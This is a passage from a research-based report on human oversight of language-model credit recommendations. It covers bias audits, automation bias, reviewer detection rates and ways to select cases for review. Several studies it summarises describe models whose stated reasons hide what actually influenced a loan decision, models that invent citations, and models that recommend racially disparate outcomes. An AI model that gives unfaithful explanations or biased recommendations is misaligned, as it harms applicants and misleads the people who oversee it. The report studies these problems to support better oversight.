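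There is much less evidence on credit than on legal AI, and the closest thing to an error rate comes from the small Erste Bank test. *From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 survey of legal AI, reports that independent tests appear slowly and measure different tasks, so even the legal figures are hard to compare. A lender also cannot assume that a newer model will make fewer errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, though stronger models released since then may well do better. To know the error rate of its own pipeline, a lender has to measure it by having someone compare a few hundred recommendations with their sources, claim by claim.

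### Why discrimination rarely shows in one file

A decline that cites a high debt ratio looks the same whether or not the applicant's origin influenced the decision. To detect that influence, the officer would need to compare the result with that of an applicant who differs only in origin, but the screen shows no such applicant.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications. The versions differed only in whether the applicant was labelled Black or white and in which of three credit scores the applicant had. The researchers gave all 6,000 to GPT-4 Turbo and asked whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

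Bowen and colleagues found that the model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. For applications with a credit score one standard deviation below the average, the gaps grew to 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for interest. They estimated that the larger interest gap would add about $35,700 in interest over a 30-year mortgage. They found similar patterns in eight models from three developers, and disparities also appeared when they replaced the racial label with names or cities. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 points to 0.14.

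An 8.5-point gap means about 85 more declines per 1,000 applications. Each decline may look reasonable on its own, because the gap was widest among weaker applications, where there are plausible grounds for refusal.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably show a reviewer what influenced its recommendation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) had seven models decide on up to 2,500 invented loan applications and explain their decisions, then changed one feature at a time. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over the whole set, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the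 decision flipped.

The direction is the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found. In loan approval, five of the seven models favoured women and two favoured ethnic minorities. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. The language and tone effects, of 2 to 5 points, could matter to a European lender whose pipeline processes applicants' letters, because fluency in the local language is correlated with national origin. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias" and leave others to judge whether it is unfair.

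The most recent of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no reliable difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications for jobs, credit and emergency care that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This result is more encouraging than those from 2024, but it covers only names, which are a weak demographic signal, and only 12 credit files in many versions. When the models ranked credit applicants side by side, the test was also too coarse to exclude a small penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating the result as a certificate of fairness. They also found that an applicant's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as any demographic signal.

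With results pointing three ways, neither an officer nor a lender can guess what its own pipeline does. The lender can run the comparison itself, though. Suppose it reruns 1,000 past applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 910 pairs the result is the same. In 60 the system approves only the man, and in 30 only the woman. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, ignores the matching pairs and asks whether the others split unevenly:

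(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so this lender's result suggests that names affect its recommendations. Swapping names would still miss the parental leave error, because the old clause disadvantages fathers and mothers on leave equally. The lender can detect that harm only by comparing outcomes between groups of real applicants.

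### Do explanations help people find errors?

Experiments suggest caution about using explanations, the obvious choice for the tools Article 14 calls for to help people interpret the output. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of these facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a language model, which was introduced as a different AI that had checked the answer.

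| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted (70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the two rows above) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

People with the explanation accepted almost everything and caught only about half as many errors as people with the paragraphs, but were just as confident. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so a lender that measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanation saved time without doing harm. For answers that combined several points, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation.

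The participants were not credit officers, and the researchers had instructed the model that wrote the explanations to justify the answer it was given. The setting is therefore artificial, but the explanations are fairly similar to a generated recommendation, because the language model in a credit pipeline also writes a case for an outcome.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but a more fluent model gives them fewer such clues.

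Explanations seem less harmful when the evidence is easy to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could reveal two evidence passages with a click. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and some participants used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim. A credit officer who has already reviewed dozens of files that day may be less diligent, which the lender can check in its click logs.

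Highlighting has a mixed record. According to the research summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), highlights based on the model's confidence helped people catch errors in one laboratory study. In another, marking uncertainty word by word reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad. On a credit screen, a highlight over "last three months" would confirm the quotation but might draw the reviewer's eye away from the date at the top of the page.

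Automatic claim checkers can do part of the reviewer's work, but they raise false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, working in several steps with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false. All the models struggled with subtler errors.

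Even a better checker would put a green tick next to the incorrect decline of the parental leave applicant if it only compared each sentence with its citation, because the old clause does support the sentence. The lender should therefore label the tick "quotation matches source" rather than "verified". For sums and dates, ordinary software is cheaper and applies fixed rules.

### What the screen should show

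The evidence favours showing officers sources rather than more prose. But in most of these experiments the sources contained what people needed to find the error, whereas in the parental leave case the cited passage supports the wrong answer. So the passage alone is not enough. The screen needs five things:

- **Source passages in context.** The officer sees the cited clause with the text before and after it, and can open the full document. This reveals provisos and clauses that the software has cut in half.
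- **Version dates.** Each passage carries the dates on which it took effect and stopped applying, next to the date of the application. A superseded passage gets a plain warning.
- **Passages the reranker rejected.** Showing all 45 would bury the officer. The screen can pick out those that share a topic or clause number with a cited passage.
- **Missing mandatory clauses.** If the application records parental leave and the current clause did not reach the model, the screen names the clause and links to it.
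- **The raw data.** The officer sees monthly income for the whole period the policy might count, and not only the figure the system used.

For the applicant on parental leave, each of the last four items would have given the officer a chance to catch the error. The old clause would have shown an end date, and the rejected passages would have included the first half of the current clause, with its newer date. The missing-clause warning would have named the rule. The 24 months of income would have shown a sudden drop that any lending officer would want to ask about.

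This material probably belongs above the generated text, or at least beside it. If the officer has to leave the page to find a source, it is easiest to rely on the explanation.

All of this takes time. The people in Irons and colleagues' experiment needed about half a minute to judge one short fact against three paragraphs. A credit file is harder, and somebody's loan depends on it. The following budget for the parental leave case is an estimate, not a measurement, and assumes a trained officer and a screen with all five elements:

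| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the application and the recommendation | 1 |
| Compare 24 months of income with the bank statements | 3 |
| Read the cited clauses in context and check their dates | 2 |
| Look at related rejected passages and missing clauses | 2 |
| Decide whether the clause covers her kind of leave | 2 |
| Recalculate the instalment as a share of income | 1 |
| Record the decision and the reasons | 1 |
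| **Total** | **12** |

Without the dates, the rejected passages and the warning, the officer would have to search the manual by hand, which could easily double the total review time. A simple file with a regular salary and no exception clause might take five minutes to review.

If each of the 2,500 proposed declines took twelve minutes to review, the lender would need 500 hours a month, or more than three officers working on nothing else. An officer who has to close 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read the recommendation and open one citation.

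## How well people catch wrong automated outputs

A credit officer with twelve minutes and all the right sources on the screen may still miss the error in the parental leave case. To judge how likely that is, a designer needs two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random has a detection rate of 50%, but also a false override rate of 50%, so their review does not help separate wrong outputs from correct ones.

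The second rate changes the picture of Irons and colleagues' experiment. The published averages imply that people with three source paragraphs, who caught about 81% of the wrong answers, also rejected about 16% of the correct ones. For people with an AI explanation, the two rates were about 41% and 2%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates:

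d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people do no better than guessing. By this rough calculation the two groups are almost equal, at about 1.9 and 1.8. The paragraphs seem to have made people stricter without making them much better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Strictness is still useful when reviewing declines, as long as rejecting a decline leads to a second look and not straight to a loan.

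### Bankers who ignored good advice and absorbed a bias

The experiment closest to credit review comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources, for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

To create a task with a known outcome, the researchers had 528 members of the public play an investment game. Each borrower received 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The bankers then saw 12 pairs of borrowers and picked one from each pair to lend to. They knew each borrower's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and the bankers' pay depended on how much their chosen borrowers repaid. The human resources staff made similar choices about people who had added up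 numbers within a time limit.

About a third of the professionals worked alone, and the others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" model left both out. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

| Average repayment on 100 points lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
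|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Borrowers the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The average borrower repaid 108 points, so the bankers did about as well as if they had chosen borrowers at random, and AI advice didn't help them. Across both professions, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. They often rejected advice, but there was no sign that they could tell which advice was bad.

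The model's bias did affect participants' decisions, though. Without AI, participants overall favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed no clear preference. With the generic model, the preference for women became a preference for men, most clearly among male participants, and Italians were disadvantaged. The fair model removed the gender gap, but participants' own preferences about nationality still influenced their decisions. Despite the warning, they followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. This is discouraging for Article 14(4)(b), which relies on awareness.

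In their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. How much participants said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it, so a lender can't learn much by asking its officers whether they trust the system too much.

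The experiment is a limited guide to credit review. The grades were plus and minus signs with no written argument, and there was no credit policy to apply. The researchers also had no separate set of people to test the models on, so the AI's advantage may be somewhat overstated. Because nobody planted known errors, the experiment didn't measure what share of errors people catch.

### Lay people predicting loan defaults

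Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk score. In March 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 members of the American public to estimate how likely real borrowers were to default. Another 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of release before trial. Everyone judged 40 cases, and each estimate earned a score:

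score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Someone who puts the risk at 50% every time scores 0.75.

| Condition | Loans | Pretrial release |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| Model's prediction shown | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| Own prediction first, then the model's | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Model's prediction, then the real outcome after each case | 0.779 | 0.751 |
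| Model alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

In Green and Chen's experiments, people did better with the model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone. They also could not tell when the model was wrong. Green and Chen compared how strongly people relied on each prediction with how good that prediction was, for five ways of showing the model in two settings. People relied more on the better predictions in only one of these ten combinations, in the loan setting when they also saw an explanation of the prediction. Even there, the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy. Where people's confidence was related to their performance at all, the more confident people did worse.

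A risk score can also change how people act on a correct estimate. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 lay people make simulated decisions about government home improvement loans or pretrial release. When people saw a risk score, they predicted risk more accurately but became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they granted 8.3% less aid. In the pretrial setting, the score increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A lender that checked only the accuracy of its officers' risk estimates would see an improvement and miss the additional loan refusals.

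The participants were lay people doing short online tasks. Green and Chen cite research in which financial professionals were at least as prone as the public to some of the relevant biases, such as loss aversion. But officials at work may give scores less attention than volunteers do. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

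### Are people and AI better together?

The largest pooled estimate comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments. It compares each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and expresses the difference as Hedges' g:

g = c × (mean of the combination − mean of the better one alone) / pooled standard deviation

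The factor c, slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. The average g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combinations did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents search for new experiments and update the estimate, which is now −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

This comparison is demanding because a combination can fall short of the AI alone and still beat the person alone, as happened in Green and Chen's loan study. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to people, so a lender might also reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for fewer unjust declines.

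Whether the person or the AI is better at the task matters more for design than the average result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance when people were better at the task and worsened it when the AI was better. Credit review includes both kinds of task. Officers probably won't improve on a well-tested default score by adjusting it. They are more likely to improve on the AI's reading of an exception clause, if they know the policy and can see the current version.

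### Physicians and wrong advice with a citation

The most useful figures on written advice from a language model come from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's advice. When the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time (confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

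The physicians also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. This made a large difference:

| | No source judged supportive | At least one source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own correct answer against wrong advice | 92% | 35% |
| Took over the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |

The supporting citations were not assigned at random, and some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The 35% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a citation. It is still the published figure that best fits the parental leave case, because the superseded clause does support the decline.

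It also qualifies the earlier finding, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. A source probably helps when it contradicts the answer or doesn't support it, but may do harm when it appears to confirm a wrong answer. Showing the cited passage without its dates could make an officer less likely to catch the error.

Some of the older results have held up with language models, and others remain untested. The physicians and Irons and colleagues' participants both accepted many wrong answers, as automation bias would predict, and the pooled loss from combining people with AI has grown as new experiments came in. But nobody seems to have repeated the Joint Research Centre's lending task or Green and Chen's loan tests with a current language model. Those studies used simple statistical models that gave a number or a grade. Bankers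 who dismiss a plus sign might well respond differently to a fluent paragraph that cites their employer's policy.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Several mechanisms could explain these results, and for most of them the evidence comes from outside lending:

| Mechanism | Evidence in credit | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Mixed: bankers mostly ignored the AI's grades, but a biased model shifted choices | Physicians and radiologists followed wrong advice |
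| Anchoring on the first answer seen | Indirect: lay people predicted defaults better when they judged first | The same result for pretrial release |
| Lower vigilance when errors are rare | No direct test | Inferred from monitoring and search tasks, such as baggage screening |
| Time pressure | No direct test | Inferred from experiments on the effort of checking |
| Selective overriding | Direct: professionals' own preferences shaped their choices with and without AI | Racial disparities in pretrial decisions |
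| Loss of skill | No direct test | Inferred from medicine and aviation |

The evidence for anchoring is weaker than it looks. In Green and Chen's loan test, people who judged first did better than people without a model (0.799 against 0.757) even before they saw the model's prediction for that case. Those who judged first had apparently learned from the model's earlier predictions, so judging first may have worked partly as training. The result is also slight evidence against the worry about lost skill, although 40 cases in one sitting can't show how three years of reading drafted recommendations would affect an officer's skill.

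When errors are rare, people who expect the next file to be correct will probably catch fewer of them than laboratory experiments suggest. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the answers were wrong. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people question a language model, two of the three responses each participant saw contained a mistake. If the 115 wrong recommendations were the invented lender's only errors, an officer reading all 10,000 files would see, on average, one error in every 87 files.

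Time pressure makes officers worse at catching wrong outputs, because finding each error means leaving more files unfinished. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had more to gain from checking it. This suggests that a target of 200 files a day would make officers rely on wrong advice more.

Selective overriding has the best evidence in lending, and it is also the mechanism that a check on the software alone will miss. Green and Chen's pretrial test puts a number on it. They measured how far the model moved people away from the judgement that people made without it:

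influence = (prediction with the model − prediction without it) / (model's prediction − prediction without it)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the model, and 1 means that they copied it. When the model's risk estimate was higher than people's own, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The study's loan data had no demographic information, so the same analysis wasn't possible for borrowers.

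Loan officers also have an incentive to accept proposed declines. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* points out that a lender sees its mistakes only when it was lenient. If an officer overrides a proposed decline and the borrower defaults, the default is attributed to the officer, but nobody learns that an applicant who was wrongly declined would have repaid. An officer who reacts sensibly to these incentives will override approvals more readily than declines, while the applicant on parental leave needs an officer who is willing to override a decline.

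Even with good data, a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that proof requires comparing the decision with a known unbiased outcome, and that people may disagree about that outcome when the question is one of fairness. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable method of proof for now. The parental leave case is easier because the current policy specifies 24 months. Disputes are more likely over files where policy leaves the officer discretion.

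### Green's objection and the replies

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if people catch errors this unreliably. Ben Green makes this argument about public agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies. The policies rely on people to correct the algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. Requiring oversight then reassures the public and makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. When something goes wrong, the official who signed off gets the blame, not the people who chose or built the software. Green wants institutions to take responsibility instead, and argues that an agency should have evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before it relies on them to do so.

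The objection is uncomfortable for a lender. Suppose the hypothetical lender truthfully told its supervisor that an officer reviews every decline. The applicant on parental leave would still lose her loan, and in an internal investigation the officer would be the last person to have handled the file.

Green's argument applies less fully to the EU AI Act than to a rule that relies on human review alone, because the Act also places duties on providers for data, accuracy and record-keeping. A signature by the deployer's officer doesn't remove those duties. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the research as mixed and point to cases where operators did identify a system's errors. Removing the officer would also leave nobody to reverse a wrong decline before it reached the applicant.

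Johann Laux, who wrote with Baum on the distinction between taking part in a decision and overseeing it, starts from much the same evidence as Green. In a 2023 article he argues for "institutionalised distrust". Democracies limit terms, require reasons, let several people decide together and open decisions to challenge because they don't assume that officeholders are competent and well-meaning. Laux would design human oversight on the same principles. In a bank, this could mean rotating reviewers between teams, having someone outside the lending department reread a sample of confirmed declines, and checking reviewers' approvals as well. The proposal is sensible and closer to Green's position than one would expect of a reply, but Laux argues from institutional design and doesn't measure the effect on error rates.

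Sterz and colleagues ask instead what has to be true of the individual overseer. They name four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the system or its effects. A credit officer has this if an approval takes effect against the system's proposal, and lacks it if a manager routinely reinstates the decline.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it. The officer in the parental leave case lacks this.
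- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Several hours of near-identical files make that difficult.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. An officer whose bonus depends on closed files has a competing aim.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This partly answers Green's point about blame. An officer who couldn't have known about the 24-month rule wasn't in a position to prevent the error, and the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen or left the old clause in the collection.

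The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that the fourth condition is hard to meet in practice. The 13 professionals interviewed, four of them from banking, generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The four conditions are also a checklist and don't measure how many errors an officer catches, so an officer who meets all of them reasonably well can still miss one error in three.

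### Assumptions that the European Data Protection Supervisor rejects

Regulators have begun to take the sceptical evidence on board. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, challenges a series of common assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025):

| Rejected assumption | The EDPS's example | A counterpart in the credit pipeline |
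|---|---|---|
| The system will operate only under expected conditions | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | The query template has no field for the applicant's circumstances |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness | The model confirms a decline when it should abstain |
| Automation leaves human judgement unaffected | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong | The officer reads the drafted decline before the file |
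| A supervised system makes no automated decisions | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a risk tool's recommendation | Officers confirm 99% of proposed declines |
| The human operator has authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use | A junior analyst needs a manager's signature to depart from the recommendation |
| People and machines together do better | Pilots struggled to override the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control | An officer adjusts a sound default score and makes it worse |

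The radiology study is the strongest experimental evidence for the third assumption. When 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, their accuracy fell significantly when a suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that experience will protect senior officers from the same effect. Some of the other examples are less relevant. The Tesla crash, for instance, has more to do with sensors than with supervision.

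Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume the system is operating autonomously and to arrange oversight accordingly. The document offers no legal interpretation, and the EDPS has no power over private lenders. But the document's reasoning is close to the Court of Justice's in *SCHUFA*, and a national authority could easily adopt it.

### Which remedies have worked

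No general method reliably makes people more accurate when they use AI advice, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once. Individual remedies have had some success, mostly in small or artificial tests.

**Judging before seeing the output** has the best evidence for lending. In Green and Chen's loan test, it raised the average score from 0.802 to 0.813, about as much as using a model that was 1.35% better. In the pretrial test, it also cut the difference in how much the model influenced decisions about Black and white defendants from 0.38 to 0.07. The gain in accuracy is small, but the reduced racial difference is a strong reason to try this approach.

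Recording a first view before reading the recommendation adds a judgement to every file. If each took one minute, 2,500 proposed declines would need about 42 more hours a month. In the parental leave case, an officer who worked out the applicant's income before reading the recommendation would at least notice that the income had halved four months earlier. Whether the officer then found the right clause would depend on how well they knew the policy.

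**Feedback on outcomes** made predictions worse. When Green and Chen's participants learned after each case whether the borrower had defaulted, their average score fell from 0.802 to 0.779. Many seem to have reacted to the yes-or-no outcomes by making yes-or-no predictions. The share of loan predictions at exactly 0% risk rose by a factor of 2.8 after the first case. Lenders couldn't give this feedback after each case anyway, because defaults take months to appear and declined applicants have no loan to default on.

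Feedback on policy errors may well work better than feedback on loan outcomes, but Green and Chen didn't test it. An officer who is told "you confirmed a decline that cited a withdrawn clause" learns a rule that applies to the next case, whereas knowing that one borrower defaulted does little to help predict whether the next one will. Sterz and colleagues report that training in general has had inconsistent effects, as has showing people the system's confidence.

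**Required justification** has only indirect support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with erroneous risk scores, cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions to others. This is encouraging, but the finding doesn't come from a trial of a text box on a credit screen. The details of the requirement probably matter. If officers have to write reasons only when they override the system, agreeing is quicker, which gives them a small incentive to accept errors. Asking for one sentence either way would avoid this, though some officers would paste in stock phrases.

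**Prompts to deliberate** have reduced over-reliance in several experiments, as *Is That Clear?* reports, though people tended to like them less. Questions that make readers reason about a language model's answer have also helped people spot flawed claims. On a credit screen, the question might be "Over how many months does current policy average this applicant's income?" A question about the right issue is more useful than a general request to think carefully, but somebody has to write it, and it can only cover errors the lender has already thought of.

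**A second reviewer** is the most expensive remedy, and its benefit depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each officer alone catches 35% of a certain kind of error. If their misses are independent, together they catch:

1 − (1 − 0.35)² ≈ 58%

If the same misleading clause fools both officers, they still catch only 35%. A second review of every proposed decline would also double the review time from 500 to 1,000 hours a month. Two officers looking at the same screen are unlikely to judge independently. A second reviewer who starts from the policy manual without seeing the recommendation would be a better use of the time. None of the experiments described here tested a second human reviewer of language-model advice, so both percentages are calculated rather than measured.

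### What detection rate can a designer assume?

For credit officers who review recommendations from a retrieval-augmented system, the evidence gives no defensible range. The Joint Research Centre studied the right profession but didn't measure detection, and the studies that did measure something close to it involved other people and other tasks:

| Who reviewed what | Share of wrong outputs caught or resisted |
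|---|---|
| Physicians, with no cited source they judged supportive | 92% |
| Members of the public, with three source paragraphs | about 81% |
| Members of the public, with the full article | about 74% |
| Physicians, all wrong advice | 65% |
| Members of the public, with an AI explanation | about 41% |
| Physicians, with a cited source they judged supportive | 35% |

The middle of this list would be a poor estimate because the physicians' figures count only cases where they had been right on their own, and errors were far more common in both experiments than they would be at a lender.

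A designer can still use the list to test how much a plan depends on the reviewers. Of the invented lender's 115 wrong recommendations, 27 misapply the right clause. With the sources side by side, officers might catch 74–81% of these, or 20 to 22. The other 88 are omission errors. If all of them came with a plausible citation and every officer knew the missing rule, officers would catch about 31 at the physicians' 35% rate. If no officer knew the rule and nothing on the screen pointed to it, they might catch none.

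Reviewers who checked every file would then miss between 62 and 95 of the 115 errors, a detection rate of roughly 17–46%. These are planning figures based on detection rates measured elsewhere, and the true rate could be lower if reviewers are tired or errors are rare. A lender that wants to claim a higher rate in its Article 14 documentation should have measured it on its own officers.

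## Choosing which applications a person reviews and at what moment

At twelve minutes each, the estimate for the parental leave case, the invented lender would need 2,000 hours a month to review all 10,000 applications. Suppose it has about four officers, who together have 667 hours a month. It can give every case four minutes, or give some cases more time and leave the others unreviewed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that reviewers who are short of time become more lenient, and that an organisation learns only of the errors its reviewers catch. Four-minute reviews would therefore let more errors through and make the system look better than it is.

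The lender's choice determines which of the month's 115 wrong recommendations reach an officer. Suppose 90 of them are wrongful declines and 25 are wrongful approvals.

### Six ways to select cases

| Rule | Errors it reaches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | All 115 | None in principle, but officers have only four minutes each |
| Every proposed decline | The 90 wrongful declines, including confident omission errors | The 25 wrongful approvals |
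| Cases near the score threshold | Errors that a small change in the score would reverse | Omission errors and wrongful approvals far from the threshold |
| Score and generated reasoning disagree | Errors in one component that the other does not share | Omission errors and wrongful approvals on which both agree |
| Cases the system marks as uncertain | Missing or unclear material that the system notices | Confident omission errors and confident wrongful approvals |
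| Random sample | Every kind of error, in proportion | Nearly all individual errors |

If an officer reviews every proposed decline, the lender does not have to predict where the system goes wrong. The officer sees declines caused by omission errors even when the system gives them high confidence scores. However, this rule misses wrongful approvals. Suppose policy counts income from a fixed-term contract only until the contract ends, and the search misses that clause. The system approves a loan the applicant cannot afford, and nobody reviews it. Some of these errors come to light months later, when the borrower is already in trouble and missing payments.

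Reviewing applications near the score threshold makes sense if the main worry is the score, because a slightly different estimate would change their result. But a missing clause has little to do with the score. If errors are no more common near the threshold than elsewhere, reviewing the 1,000 closest applications would reach about 12 of the 115. A wrong income figure can also push a case away from the limit. If the applicant on parental leave had asked for a loan with a €900 instalment, the old clause would have put the instalment at 60% of her income instead of the correct 33%, making the case look like a clear decline.

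Quirini and colleagues' design uses disagreement between the score and the reasoning as the signal for human review. This works when the language model has the right clause but the score is based on the wrong income. In the parental leave case, both used three months of income, so they agreed and there was no signal for review.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a lender that uses a second one to check the first may still miss errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Combining different kinds of models may not solve this either. In *Decision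 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a specialised grading model's confident errors.

Disagreement between models is still more useful for flagging applications for human review than for choosing the answer by vote. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so some other model had the right answer for about five in six of the best model's errors. Comparing models would not help with omission errors in the credit pipeline if every model received the same five passages, so the second model has to run its own search of the policy manual.

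A random sample catches few errors, but it is the only practical way to estimate how many wrongful approvals there are. With 25 wrongful approvals among 7,500, a sample of 300 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested whether directing human checks to the less reliable tasks gives the same precision with less work. This method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey. For most lenders, a plain random sample is probably good enough, and it is easier to explain to an auditor.

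### Letting the system pass cases on

Under selective prediction, a system decides only the cases where its estimated error is below a limit and abstains on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. In learning to defer, the system also takes the human into account as it learns which cases to decide and which to pass to an expert.

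In both, the designer needs a confidence value for each case and a threshold τ. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities to balance:

coverage(τ) = cases with confidence of at least τ / all cases

risk(τ) = wrong outputs with confidence of at least τ / cases with confidence of at least τ

Raising the confidence threshold τ sends more cases to people. If the confidence values are informative, it also lowers the error rate among the cases the system decides alone. A lender might choose the lowest τ that keeps that error rate under 0.5%.

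The result also depends on what happens to the cases that people receive. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the reliability of the whole arrangement as:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × aₕ

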